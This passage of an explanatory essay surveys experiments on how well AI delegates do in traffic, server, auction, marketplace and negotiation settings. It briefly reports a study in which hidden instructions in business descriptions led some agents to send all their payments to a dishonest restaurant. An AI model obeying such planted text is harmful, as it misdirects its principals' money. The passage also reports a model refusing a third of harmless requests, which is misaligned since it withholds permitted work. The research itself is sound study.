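Without a broadcast, almost all the agents left the crowded road together each day and crowded the other one. With the tip alone, they split fairly evenly between the two roads. When Ezaki and colleagues added the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road and left the other nearly empty, because the warning discouraged the move it predicted. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten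 groups escaped this pattern when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to day 100.

The bounds for delegates that keep learning require low regret, which these agents did not have. An agent that had stayed on the better road throughout would have averaged at most 60.8 minutes, so average regret was at least 34 minutes with the warning, 36 minutes without any broadcast, and 4 minutes with the tip alone.

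The agents' explanations suggest that their mistake came from how they reasoned about other drivers. In one run with the warning, 89% of their stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although these statements may not reflect how the model made its choice. The agents also responded more to the day's broadcast than to habit. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the travel times with the tip and warning on day 31, no agent in five runs took the recommended road that day.

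Simpler agents than LLMs can go wrong here too. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated a learning program that usually picks the road it estimates to be faster. Trips averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast, but 91 minutes when a broadcast gave the program yesterday's travel times, because its copies then moved to the emptier road together.

### The same mistake is harmless when few make it

People did far better in the same game. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants, who played 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20 and earned a bonus for shorter trips. Their average travel time was 62.0 minutes when they saw both roads' travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the instructions for people didn't ask them to anticipate others' reactions.

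Some people made the same mistake as the agents. With the warning, 11 of 120 participants took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days, as did 98 of 100 GPT agents. But other participants usually followed the tip, and together they chose the recommended road 51% of the time. The agents' mistakes added up because all the agents ran on the same model and read the same message.

Giving agents different messages reduced the loss. When 12 of the 50 agents saw the tip and warning and the other 38 saw yesterday's travel times, the average fell to 63.5 minutes. It was 71.5 minutes when everyone saw the travel times and 94.8 when everyone saw the warning. Agents that know the travel times crowd onto the emptier road, while agents that read the warning avoid it, so warning about 30% of the agents roughly balances traffic between the roads.

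Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people with 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents in groups of 20, with eight groups for each number of agents. They showed everyone the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| GPT agents in the group | Group average (minutes) | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

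With 15 agents, people chose the road that the agents avoided in 91% of their decisions. If all 15 agents stay on one road, the group's average travel time is lowest, at 70 minutes, when the five people take the other. The actual average was within a minute of that. People didn't have to understand the agents to do this. Their estimates of the share of AI players hardly depended on the true share, but they tended to leave a road after a slow day and stay after a fast one. If the agents had been delegates, their principals would have spent almost twice as long travelling as the people who chose for themselves.

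### A recovered server that too many agents try to use

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar problem when the shared information was correct and carried no warning. Sixteen agents each had one computing job and four rounds to get it processed. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then process six jobs per round, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed Server A as unavailable. Each agent was instructed to complete its own job.

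At first, many agents lacked the information to make a good choice. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a compact status report, 61% of jobs missed the deadline. Adding 69 words on how server A might recover reduced this to 7%, even though the text didn't give the recovery time.

Ezaki and colleagues then isolated the last round. Nine jobs remained, and the agents saw a record showing that server A had just completed a job. The two servers could complete eight jobs between them, for example if seven agents chose A and two chose B. This allocation is also an equilibrium, because each agent at A has a 6/7 chance of success, which would fall to 2/3 if it switched to B, and the two agents at B are certain to succeed.

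In 24 groups per model, Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made a different mistake by sending about two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server.

| Last round, nine jobs waiting | Jobs completed on average |
|---|---|
| Planner assigns each job to a server | 8.00 |
| Planner gives every agent the same odds of choosing A (74%) | 7.40 |
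| Loyal agents in equilibrium, each choosing A with the same odds (81%) | 7.29 |
| Luna, Haiku, Opus and Sol | 6.00–6.04 |
| Gemini | 4.88 |

These figures divide the loss of about two jobs into three parts. The planner loses 0.60 jobs if it can't assign agents to different servers, because the number who choose each server then varies by chance. Self-interest adds only 0.11 jobs, since loyal agents in equilibrium choose the larger server slightly too often. The remaining 1.3 jobs are lost because the agents didn't play that equilibrium. If all the others chose A, an agent had a 67% chance of success at A but would have been certain to succeed at B.

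The equilibrium assumes that agents know how many jobs remain. These agents didn't, but that explains little of the loss. When Ezaki and colleagues told the models that nine agents were waiting, Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A less often with one layout of the status report and more often with another.

### Random numbers that make agents choose differently

Ezaki and colleagues found that adding a random number to each agent's prompt could help, even without instructions on how to use it. They compared three versions of the last round: no number, one number shared by all nine agents in a group, and a different number for each agent. The shared and different numbers came from the same set, so across all groups, agents in those two versions saw the same prompts and only the grouping differed.

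| Number in the prompt | Jobs completed, Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol chose server A about as often with shared numbers (160 of 216 decisions) as with different ones (158). It still completed two more jobs per group with different numbers, because the agents no longer all chose the same server at the same time. In another test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher.

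The numbers didn't help every model. Haiku always chose A, Luna almost always did, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that agents with a number below 0.22 had to choose B and all others had to choose A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average.

Identical choices also aren't always wasteful. If only six jobs remained, or there was time for another round, Haiku and Luna lost nothing by all choosing A. Identical choices cause losses when a group's demand exceeds what its favourite option can handle before the deadline, as when many delegates write to the same few sellers in a marketplace.

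### Would better models stop making these mistakes?

The main experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, without reasoning, so stronger models might find the empty road. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the two-road game with other models and settings, with five runs for each broadcast. The table shows average travel times in minutes; the best possible is 60.

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip and warning |
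|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning effort | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning effort | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning effort | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini a lot when it was given the warning, although medium effort did worse than low effort. But the newer Luna did far worse with reasoning than without it, and the tip alone kept its agents on one road. Luna made the warning's prediction without being given the warning. In one run with only the tip, 88% of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning.

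The warning had a smaller effect on Claude and Gemini, adding only 3 and 5 minutes. This was because they already avoided the recommended road when they saw only the tip, not because they were better at the game. In the server study, Sol and Opus both used medium reasoning effort and still left server B idle.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help because the right choice depends on what the other agents conclude. An agent that reasons "Others will take the empty road, so I should stay" is right if the others do switch. When every agent runs on the same model and reads the same message, they can all reach this conclusion at once, which makes it wrong for all of them. An agent that recognised the problem could choose at random, so better models might well learn to avoid this mistake. But the results for Luna suggest that an agent can get better at anticipating others without taking this further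 step.

Perfect agents would remove only the loss caused by mistakes. That is nearly all of the loss on the two identical roads. But Ana and Ben's delegates double the waiting time without making any mistakes. On Pigou's roads, better agents could even increase the loss, as a navigation app can once most drivers use it.

Delegates built on different models might make different mistakes, and these could partly cancel out, as people's do. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixtures of models in the two-road game, but their single-model results suggest a mixture might help less than hoped, because the warning pushed GPT, Claude and Gemini agents in the same direction.

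## How close do simulated marketplaces of AI agents come to the best outcome?

Economists have long had reason to expect self-interested delegates to do well. According to the *first welfare theorem*, every equilibrium of a competitive market is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. This means no other way of sharing out the goods would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

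The proof doesn't require anyone to care about anyone else. Suppose a different allocation would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new goods must cost more than she spent, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least what they spent, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new allocation therefore costs more than the old one. But both consist of the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and no such allocation can exist.

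Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets out the theorem's conditions. Everything that matters to people must have a market, and everyone must take prices as given. People must always want slightly more of something, and any effect of one person's choices on others must have a price. Perrier adds that the theorem assumes people choose for themselves. An AI delegate may aim for something other than its principal's welfare, and the gap between the two, which is zero for a loyal delegate, is an extra loss to account for.

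The earlier examples of large losses all violated at least one of the theorem's conditions. Drivers on Pigou's second road don't pay for the delay they cause, and Ana and Ben can each influence the price of the bicycle. Real markets never meet all the conditions exactly, so the theorem alone can't predict how well AI delegates will do. Simulated marketplaces give some idea of how much is lost when different conditions fail.

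### Random traders in a double auction

The theorem also doesn't explain how a market finds its equilibrium prices. In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers keep posting bids and asks, and trade whenever a bid reaches an ask. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders with programs that chose their offers at random. Buyers' programs could not bid above their limits, and sellers' programs could not ask for less than theirs. This ban on losses was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

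For example, suppose one seller would accept 200 euros and another 800, and each draws a random ask between its limit and 1,200. A buyer who would pay up to 900 draws a random bid between 0 and 900. The bid reaches the first seller's ask 27% of the time and the second seller's only 1.4%. The first seller is therefore about 20 times as likely to make the sale, which is what a planner would want, even though both programs set their asks at random.

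Random delegates would even solve Ana and Ben's bargaining problem. If both delegates kept drawing new offers, they would eventually complete every worthwhile deal, whereas loyal delegates lose at least 16% of the surplus in equilibrium. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem because random offers are not an equilibrium. Ben would do better with a delegate that waited for a low ask, and Ana with one that waited for a high bid. If Ana and Ben both switched, they would again miss worthwhile deals.

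Markets with many traders leave less room for such tactics. In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) note that double auctions with profit-seeking people also reach efficient outcomes. They extend the random-trader result to an economy in which traders exchange two goods.

However, this result depends on the market's rules. In the original simulations, every trade cancelled all open offers and the traders drew new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this redrawing and finds that a ban on losses is no longer enough for efficiency. It also finds that traders' ability to learn then improves efficiency a lot, although it slightly reduces efficiency when offers are redrawn. A buyer whose first random bid is far too low can recover if it gets to bid again, but otherwise it needs to bid sensibly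 from the start.

### What a simple auction guarantees

Several AI models can often do the same task, at different costs and with different chances of success. In one proposed kind of market, they bid for each task. In a *first-price auction*, the highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, does the task and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. A model's *value* for a task is its expected reward minus its running cost. The planner would give each task to the model with the highest value.

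Loyal bidders shade their bids, as loyal bargainers do. This causes a loss when a stronger model shades so much more than a weaker one that the weaker one wins the auction. If every model bid exactly 80% of its value, the strongest would still win, with no loss.

Suppose a task is worth €10 to model A, while its value to model B is equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €10. B knows A's value, but A doesn't know B's. In equilibrium, A bids a random amount between €5 and €7.50. If B's value *w* is above 5, B bids 10 − 25/*w*, so at a value of €8 it bids about €6.88 and wins about two times out of three. B wins about a quarter of all auctions even though it values the task less than A does. But it mostly wins when its value is close to A's, so efficiency is 96%.

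We can bound the loss without solving for the equilibrium. Let *v* be the highest value any bidder has for the task, and suppose that bidder bid *v*/2 instead of its usual amount. If it won, it would gain *v*/2. If it lost, some rival must have bid at least *v*/2, so the platform would receive at least that much. The bidder's gain from switching plus the highest rival bid is therefore always at least *v*/2. In equilibrium, no bidder can gain by switching, so the bidders' gains and the platform's revenue must together average at least half the highest value, which means efficiency is at least 50%. A similar smoothness argument bounds the losses in road traffic.

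A cleverer switch gives a better bound. The bidder can draw a random bid *b* between 0 and (1 − 1/e)*v*, with probability density 1/(*v* − *b*). If the highest rival bid is *p*, its average gain is at least

∫ (*v* − *b*) · 1/(*v* − *b*) d*b* from *p* to (1 − 1/e)*v* = (1 − 1/e)*v* − *p*

Adding *p* back gives (1 − 1/e)*v*, so efficiency is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Each bidder needs to know only its own value to make this switch, so the bound holds however the bidders' values are related. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) credits this bound to Syrgkanis and Tardos, and cites a proof by Jin and Lu that raises it to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, when the values are independent. Neither bound can be raised even for the best equilibrium, so in the worst case a platform could not avoid the loss by recommending an equilibrium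 to the bidders.

### How competition raises the guarantee

The worst case requires one model to be so much better than its rivals that it can bid far below its value and still win. Trivedi and colleagues expect AI markets to look different, partly because developers often distil their best models into cheaper ones that perform similarly. They describe this with a *competitive floor*, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least *m* bidders have a value of at least α times the average highest value.

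Suppose two models always clear the floor, so that ε is 0. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore the winner's value, at or above the floor. The auction also secures at least 63% of what the best model could add above the floor. The guarantee is therefore

efficiency ≥ α + (1 − 1/e)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/e) + α/e

With a floor at half the average highest value, this gives 82% instead of 63%. If the floor is at 90%, it gives 96%.

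The guarantee weakens quickly if the floor sometimes fails. A model that suspects it has no serious rival will shade more, including on tasks where it does have one. Trivedi and colleagues subtract a penalty *S* from the 1/e in the last term:

efficiency ≥ (1 − 1/e) + α(1/e − *S*)

When *m* is 2, the penalty is *S* = √(1 − (1 − ε)²). It cancels the whole improvement once the floor fails on more than about 7% of tasks, however high the floor is. With more competitive models, these failures weaken the guarantee much less. If the floor is at 90% and fails on 10% of tasks, two competitive models add nothing to the 63%, but four raise it to 74% and sixteen to 84%.

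A platform can also create a floor by entering its own model and always bidding that model's full value. The model's value needs to be high on average, but not on every task. If it averages half the highest value, the guarantee is again 82%.

### A simulated market with 110 models

Trivedi and colleagues tested this with 110 models from EmbedLLM, a dataset that records how well models answered more than 30,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. A model's value for a question was its estimated chance of answering correctly, based on the 16 most similar questions, minus a cost proportional to its size. Each model was given its own value for each question and the question's group, one of 20, but only the typical values of its rivals.

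A program, rather than the models themselves, chose the bids. It calculated approximate equilibria by repeatedly adjusting each bidder's strategy to the others. Trivedi and colleagues looked for a typical equilibrium and for an especially bad one, in which each bidder made the choice that most reduced total welfare while giving up at most 5% of its possible gain. The table compares these equilibria with simpler ways to assign questions. The last column shows the group of questions on which each method did worst.

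| How a question reaches a model | Efficiency, all questions | Efficiency, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| The same model answers everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| The best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, bad equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

In the typical equilibrium, the auction achieved more than 99% of the best outcome, while the general bound guarantees only 63%. The competitive floor in this market raises the guarantee to 79.9%, which explains some of the difference, but less than half.

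Part of the auction's lead over the other methods comes from better information. The third method uses only the group a question belongs to, while each bidder can also use its own chances of success on the particular question. A planner with complete information would not need an auction, but an auction might well help a platform that has to learn what each model is good at.

To see what competition adds, Trivedi and colleagues also built markets of only four models. The highest value that any of the four had for a question was nearly the same on average in every market, but the strength of the competition differed:

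| Models in the market | Average gap between best and second-best value | Winner's shading | Loss in a bad equilibrium | Largest loss the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% | 24.2% |
| Four models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| One strong, three weak | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% | 29.9% |
| Two strong, two weak | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 27.9% |

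One strong rival was enough to remove most of the loss. Efficiency was also above 95% in the vast majority of randomly chosen groups of models, with 100,000 groups drawn for each of several market sizes.

The test shows that conflicting interests cause little loss in this kind of market if bidders play an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that AI models would do so. Trivedi and colleagues note that models still learning to bid, or using simple rules, could do considerably worse or better. Ezaki and colleagues tested commuting agents in a simpler game than this auction, and the agents still ended up far from any equilibrium. The simulation also assumes that the platform measures answer quality honestly and that models earn nothing from other sources, such as advertising.

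### Customers and businesses that negotiate through LLM agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by researchers at Microsoft, has almost the opposite strengths. LLM agents make all the choices, but customers' interests barely conflict. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

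A purchase is useful only if it meets every requirement. The customer's gain is

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase has everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs 10 dollars on average, a customer who pays 8 for the right one gains 12, but a customer who pays 8 for the wrong one loses 8.

Bansal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the open model GPT-OSS-20b), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Alibaba (two Qwen3 models), and ran each experiment five times. They compared perfect search, in which the agent received the three businesses that best matched the request, with ordinary text search, in which it had to write its own query and look through pages of ten results.

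With perfect search, the better models came close to the best possible result for customers. Bansal and colleagues list GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the models that did so, while their shorter account, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and both Claude models. With text search, all the proprietary models did worse, but they still gained more for customers than picking at random among businesses with the right items, or picking the cheapest of them without checking amenities such as parking. Qwen3-14b did poorly with either kind of search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

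### More choice led to worse purchases

One advantage of AI delegates is supposed to be that they can consider far more options than people do. Bansal and colleagues therefore raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Customers gained less with every model they tested. The table shows Microsoft's approximate figures for the restaurant market, where the best possible total gain was about 2,200 dollars:

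| Model | Customers' gain, 3 results | Customers' gain, 100 results | Share of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 91% → 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 84% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 82% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 77% → 61% |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 70% → 66% |

(Microsoft also gives a figure of 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but 1,100 matches its chart and the 44% decline that Bansal and colleagues report. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

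A longer list can't hurt a rational customer, who can ignore the extra entries. The decline must therefore come from how the agents handled the list. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted more than a hundred businesses per customer, but its customers were still worse off than with three results.

The agents' habit of accepting the first offer probably made this worse. In a separate test, most models chose the first of three offers between 80% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first business to respond. The advantage was less than fivefold in at least one case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Taking the first offer does little harm when every business on the list is a good match,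 but when the list has a hundred businesses, the first to reply may well be a bad match.

If agents keep this habit, a business has more to gain from replying faster than from lowering its price or improving its service. A business could also try to deceive the agents. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to some restaurants' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions could make GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the smaller Qwen3 model send all their payments to the dishonest restaurant.

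Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. That fits their results, but their experiment left little room for any other cause. They created three candidate businesses for each customer, and no customer's order was part of another's, so one customer's good purchase did not prevent anyone else's. If hundreds of agents had wanted the same restaurant table, even perfect search would not have got all of them what they wanted. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

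The welfare measure counts only customers, which affects the size of the losses. Take the meal with an average price of 10 dollars and a value of 20, and leave out the cost of cooking it:

| Purchase | Customer's gain | Business's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right meal for 8 dollars | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right meal for 11 dollars | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong meal for 8 dollars | −8 | 8 | 0 |

A customer who pays 11 dollars instead of 8 loses a quarter of their possible gain, but the business receives the extra 3 dollars, so the total gain is unchanged. Buying the wrong meal reduces both the customer's gain and the total. A market's efficiency could therefore be higher than the fraction of the best possible gain that its customers get. The difference depends on how often agents overpaid and how often they bought the wrong thing.

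### What happens if everyone's agent sends more messages

In the Magentic Marketplace, a business can answer every message at no cost. A real business needs someone to read each request for a quote, or has to pay for the computing power to process it. If customers' agents can send requests for free, this attention is a shared resource without a price, like space on a road without tolls.

Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan simulated this problem in 2026 and described the results in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on Strange Loop Canon. They published code with the essay, which has not been peer reviewed. Their market matches customers with service providers, such as contractors. Each customer has hidden preferences, represented by six weights that add up to 1, for attributes such as price, availability or distance. The quality of a match is the sum of the provider's scores on these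 attributes, each multiplied by the customer's weight for it. The simulation then subtracts the cost of searching. A match happens only if it is good enough for both sides.

The customers describe what they want either on a standard form or in their own words. An LLM turns the customers' own words into estimated weights. Some jobs, such as repairing a historic staircase, are hard to describe on a form. With few customers, the LLM improved matches. Most of the benefit came from extracting more information from the customers' text rather than asking follow-up questions.

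The benefit disappeared when every customer had an agent that could contact providers. Requests rose fivefold, the share that received an answer fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

These figures imply that the simulation makes overloaded providers answer fewer requests in total. For every 100 requests at the start, providers answered 48. At full adoption, those 100 requests became 500, and providers answered only about 10. If they had kept answering 48, the response rate would have been about 10% instead of 2%. The drop is plausible if sorting through messages leaves less time for replies, but a provider with a good filter might avoid it. The 88% is best treated as the result of one set of assumptions, not as a forecast.

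A simpler example shows that a large loss is possible even without this effect. Suppose 100 customers each have one ideal plumber among ten, and each plumber is ideal for ten of them. Each customer values the ideal plumber at 100 euros and any other at 40. Each plumber can answer eight messages a day and chooses which ones at random.

If every agent writes only to its customer's ideal plumber, 80% of customers get an answer, and the average gain is 80 euros. But a loyal agent will also write to four other plumbers in case the ideal one doesn't reply, which raises its own customer's expected gain to about 88 euros. When all the agents do this, each plumber gets 50 messages and answers 16% of them. The average gain falls to about 33 euros, because many replies go to customers who would be better served by another plumber or have already found a better one. An agent that went back to a single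 message would reduce its customer's expected gain to 16 euros.

Now suppose each message costs 11 euros. A backup message gains a customer at most 10 euros on average, so no loyal agent sends one. The average surplus returns to 80 euros, of which customers keep 69 and the plumbers receive the rest. The agents are still just as selfish, but the price makes them take the plumbers' attention into account.

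Strange Loop Canon reports that a price also worked in the larger simulation, where it recovered most of the lost welfare. This simulation used an exchange with money instead of a fee for each message, so agents could use prices to show how strongly they wanted a match. The exchange also reduced the number of contacts. If 100 customers each negotiate with 300 businesses, they need 30,000 conversations, but if everyone deals with an exchange, they need only 400 connections.

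*The Coasean Singularity?* also argues that AI agents will cause congestion and make prices less transparent, even as they make search, communication and contracts cheaper. There are early signs of congestion outside markets. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collects 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which AI may have led to a surge in requests to public services. It attributes most of the flooding to LLMs that produce text cheaply. Charging for requests would be harder here than in a market, because a fee could keep out the people who most need benefits or advice.

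### Why the results differ so much

The three simulations measure different things. Trivedi and colleagues compare their auction with the first-best outcome, and their total includes the bidders' gains and the platform's revenue. They assume users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users gain nothing. Bansal and colleagues compare customers' gains with the most that customers could get. Imas and Krishnan compare a market where everyone has an agent with the same market at lower adoption, so their 88% figure is the decline between the two and doesn't mean the market is 12% efficient.

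| | Auction for tasks | Magentic Marketplace | Congested market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the choices** | A program that finds equilibria | LLM agents | Simulated customers and providers |
| **Do principals compete?** | Yes, for tasks | Businesses do, customers barely | Yes, for providers' attention |
| **Cost of an extra message or bid to others** | None | None | Fewer answers |
| **Main result** | 99% of the first-best | Customers get 27–91% of their best possible gain, depending on the model and number of results | Welfare falls by 88% |

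This table alone doesn't show that auctions work and negotiations fail, because the auction also leaves out bidders' mistakes. Comparisons within a single simulation are more reliable. The same LLM agents did much better with three search results than with a hundred, so good search matters even when agents barely compete. The congested market recovered most of its losses when Imas and Krishnan introduced a price, so the agents' loyalty would not have caused most of the loss without free access to other people's attention.

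Market size doesn't explain the difference between good and bad results. In the auction, all 110 models could bid on every question, yet efficiency was 99%. The platform only had to find the highest of 110 numbers, and each number already reflected what a model knew about its own abilities and costs. In the Magentic Marketplace, an agent with 100 search results had to ask each restaurant to find out whether it had the right food, amenities and price.

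Better search can therefore also reduce congestion. Gemini sent about 110 messages per customer when it had 100 search results, compared with about 5 when it had three. With 100 customers and 300 businesses, the average business would receive almost 40 messages instead of fewer than two. The businesses in that simulation answered every message, so Gemini's customers suffered only from its worse choices. If each business could have answered only a few messages, other customers would have suffered too.

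## Does negotiating through AI raise or lower the joint gain?

Even when a delegate finds the right partner, the two sides can lose surplus by agreeing on poor terms or by bargaining so long that the deal loses value. Some researchers measure this loss against the first-best outcome, while others compare AI negotiators with people who negotiate for themselves.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

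Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents acting for a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and the retailer resells it for 60. The agents have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 or 40 units, and only the retailer's agent knows which.

The payment only divides the surplus, so the joint gain depends on the quantity. An extra unit costs 30 dollars and brings in 60 if someone buys it, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order therefore equals average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the spread that Liang and Xu chose, the expected surplus is about 2,161 dollars when demand is high and 961 when it is low. An order of 60 units, halfway between the two best orders, would lose 17% of the surplus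 when demand is high and 38% when it is low.

The agents take turns making offers, one per round, and can add messages. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing. Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The prompts included the payoffs and the odds but no instructions on how to bargain.

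As a benchmark, Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium for rational bargainers. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals the demand and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, it proposes a contract that only a buyer with high demand would accept, and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average, and the parties choose the right quantity almost every time. Private information does little harm because both sides know some deal is worthwhile whatever the demand, which isn't true in the setting of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

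| | Reached a deal | Rounds | Efficiency before delay | Efficiency after delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | None |
| **All nine models** | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| **Flagship** | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Mid-tier** | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline** | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

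Excluding losses from delay, the agents lost 4.6% of the first-best surplus. Poor terms in otherwise sound contracts accounted for 2.9 percentage points of this, failed negotiations for 1.1 and money-losing contracts for 0.6. Messages helped a little, as efficiency fell to 92.8% when the agents could exchange only numbers.

In the equilibrium column, the bargainers are just as loyal as the LLM agents and the buyer's demand is just as private, yet the loss is only 3.6% even when delay is costly. The other 30 points or so of the LLM agents' loss come from how they bargained.

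Much of the delay started with the sellers' opening offers. Buyers' agents that made the first offer asked for about the right quantity, averaging 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers' agents opened with 60.5 units on average, which suited neither high-demand nor low-demand buyers, so the agents needed more rounds to correct it. The flagship models took the most rounds and reached the best contracts. Giving GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget shortened its negotiations without significantly changing efficiency before counting delay.

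### What delay costs when a round takes seconds

To put a price on delay, Liang and Xu gave each side a *discount factor*, the share of a deal's value that remains after one more round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the same deal in round one. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth only 16%. The experiment used four combinations:

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Rounds | Efficiency before delay | Efficiency after delay |
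|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% |

Delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the first-best surplus. Poor terms and failed deals bring the total loss to between 25% and 39%.

These figures assume that each round costs a firm a tenth of the deal, but LLM agents exchange offers within seconds. At an interest rate of 10% a year, money takes more than a year to lose a tenth of its value. Twenty extra seconds on a deal worth $2,161 would cost about a hundredth of a cent. Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted figures as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms lose.

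A discount factor of 0.9 is more realistic if each round reduces the deal's expected value in some other way. For example, the same formula applies if there is a one-in-ten chance before every new round that the other side will give up and buy elsewhere. Waiting for a manager to approve each offer can also slow the rounds, though even a week's wait would rarely reduce a deal's value by 10%. Efficiency before the discount for delay, about 95% for all models and 99% for the flagships, is therefore the better measure for agents that bargain unsupervised over something nobody else is about to buy.

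When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the agents took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and efficiency before accounting for delay didn't change significantly. The agents were right to take more rounds when delay didn't reduce their payoffs, but with discounting they still took more rounds than the equilibrium requires.

### Contracts that lose money

The prompts told the agents to reject any contract that would lose money for their own side. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning mode, still ended up with such contracts in 36.2% and 20.0% of cases. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third baseline model, which can reason before it answers. The two weakest models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made the difference.

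In about four out of five of these contracts, the buyer's agent agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. The seller's agent can check a deal more easily because it only has to compare the payment with the production cost, while the buyer's agent has to estimate average sales.

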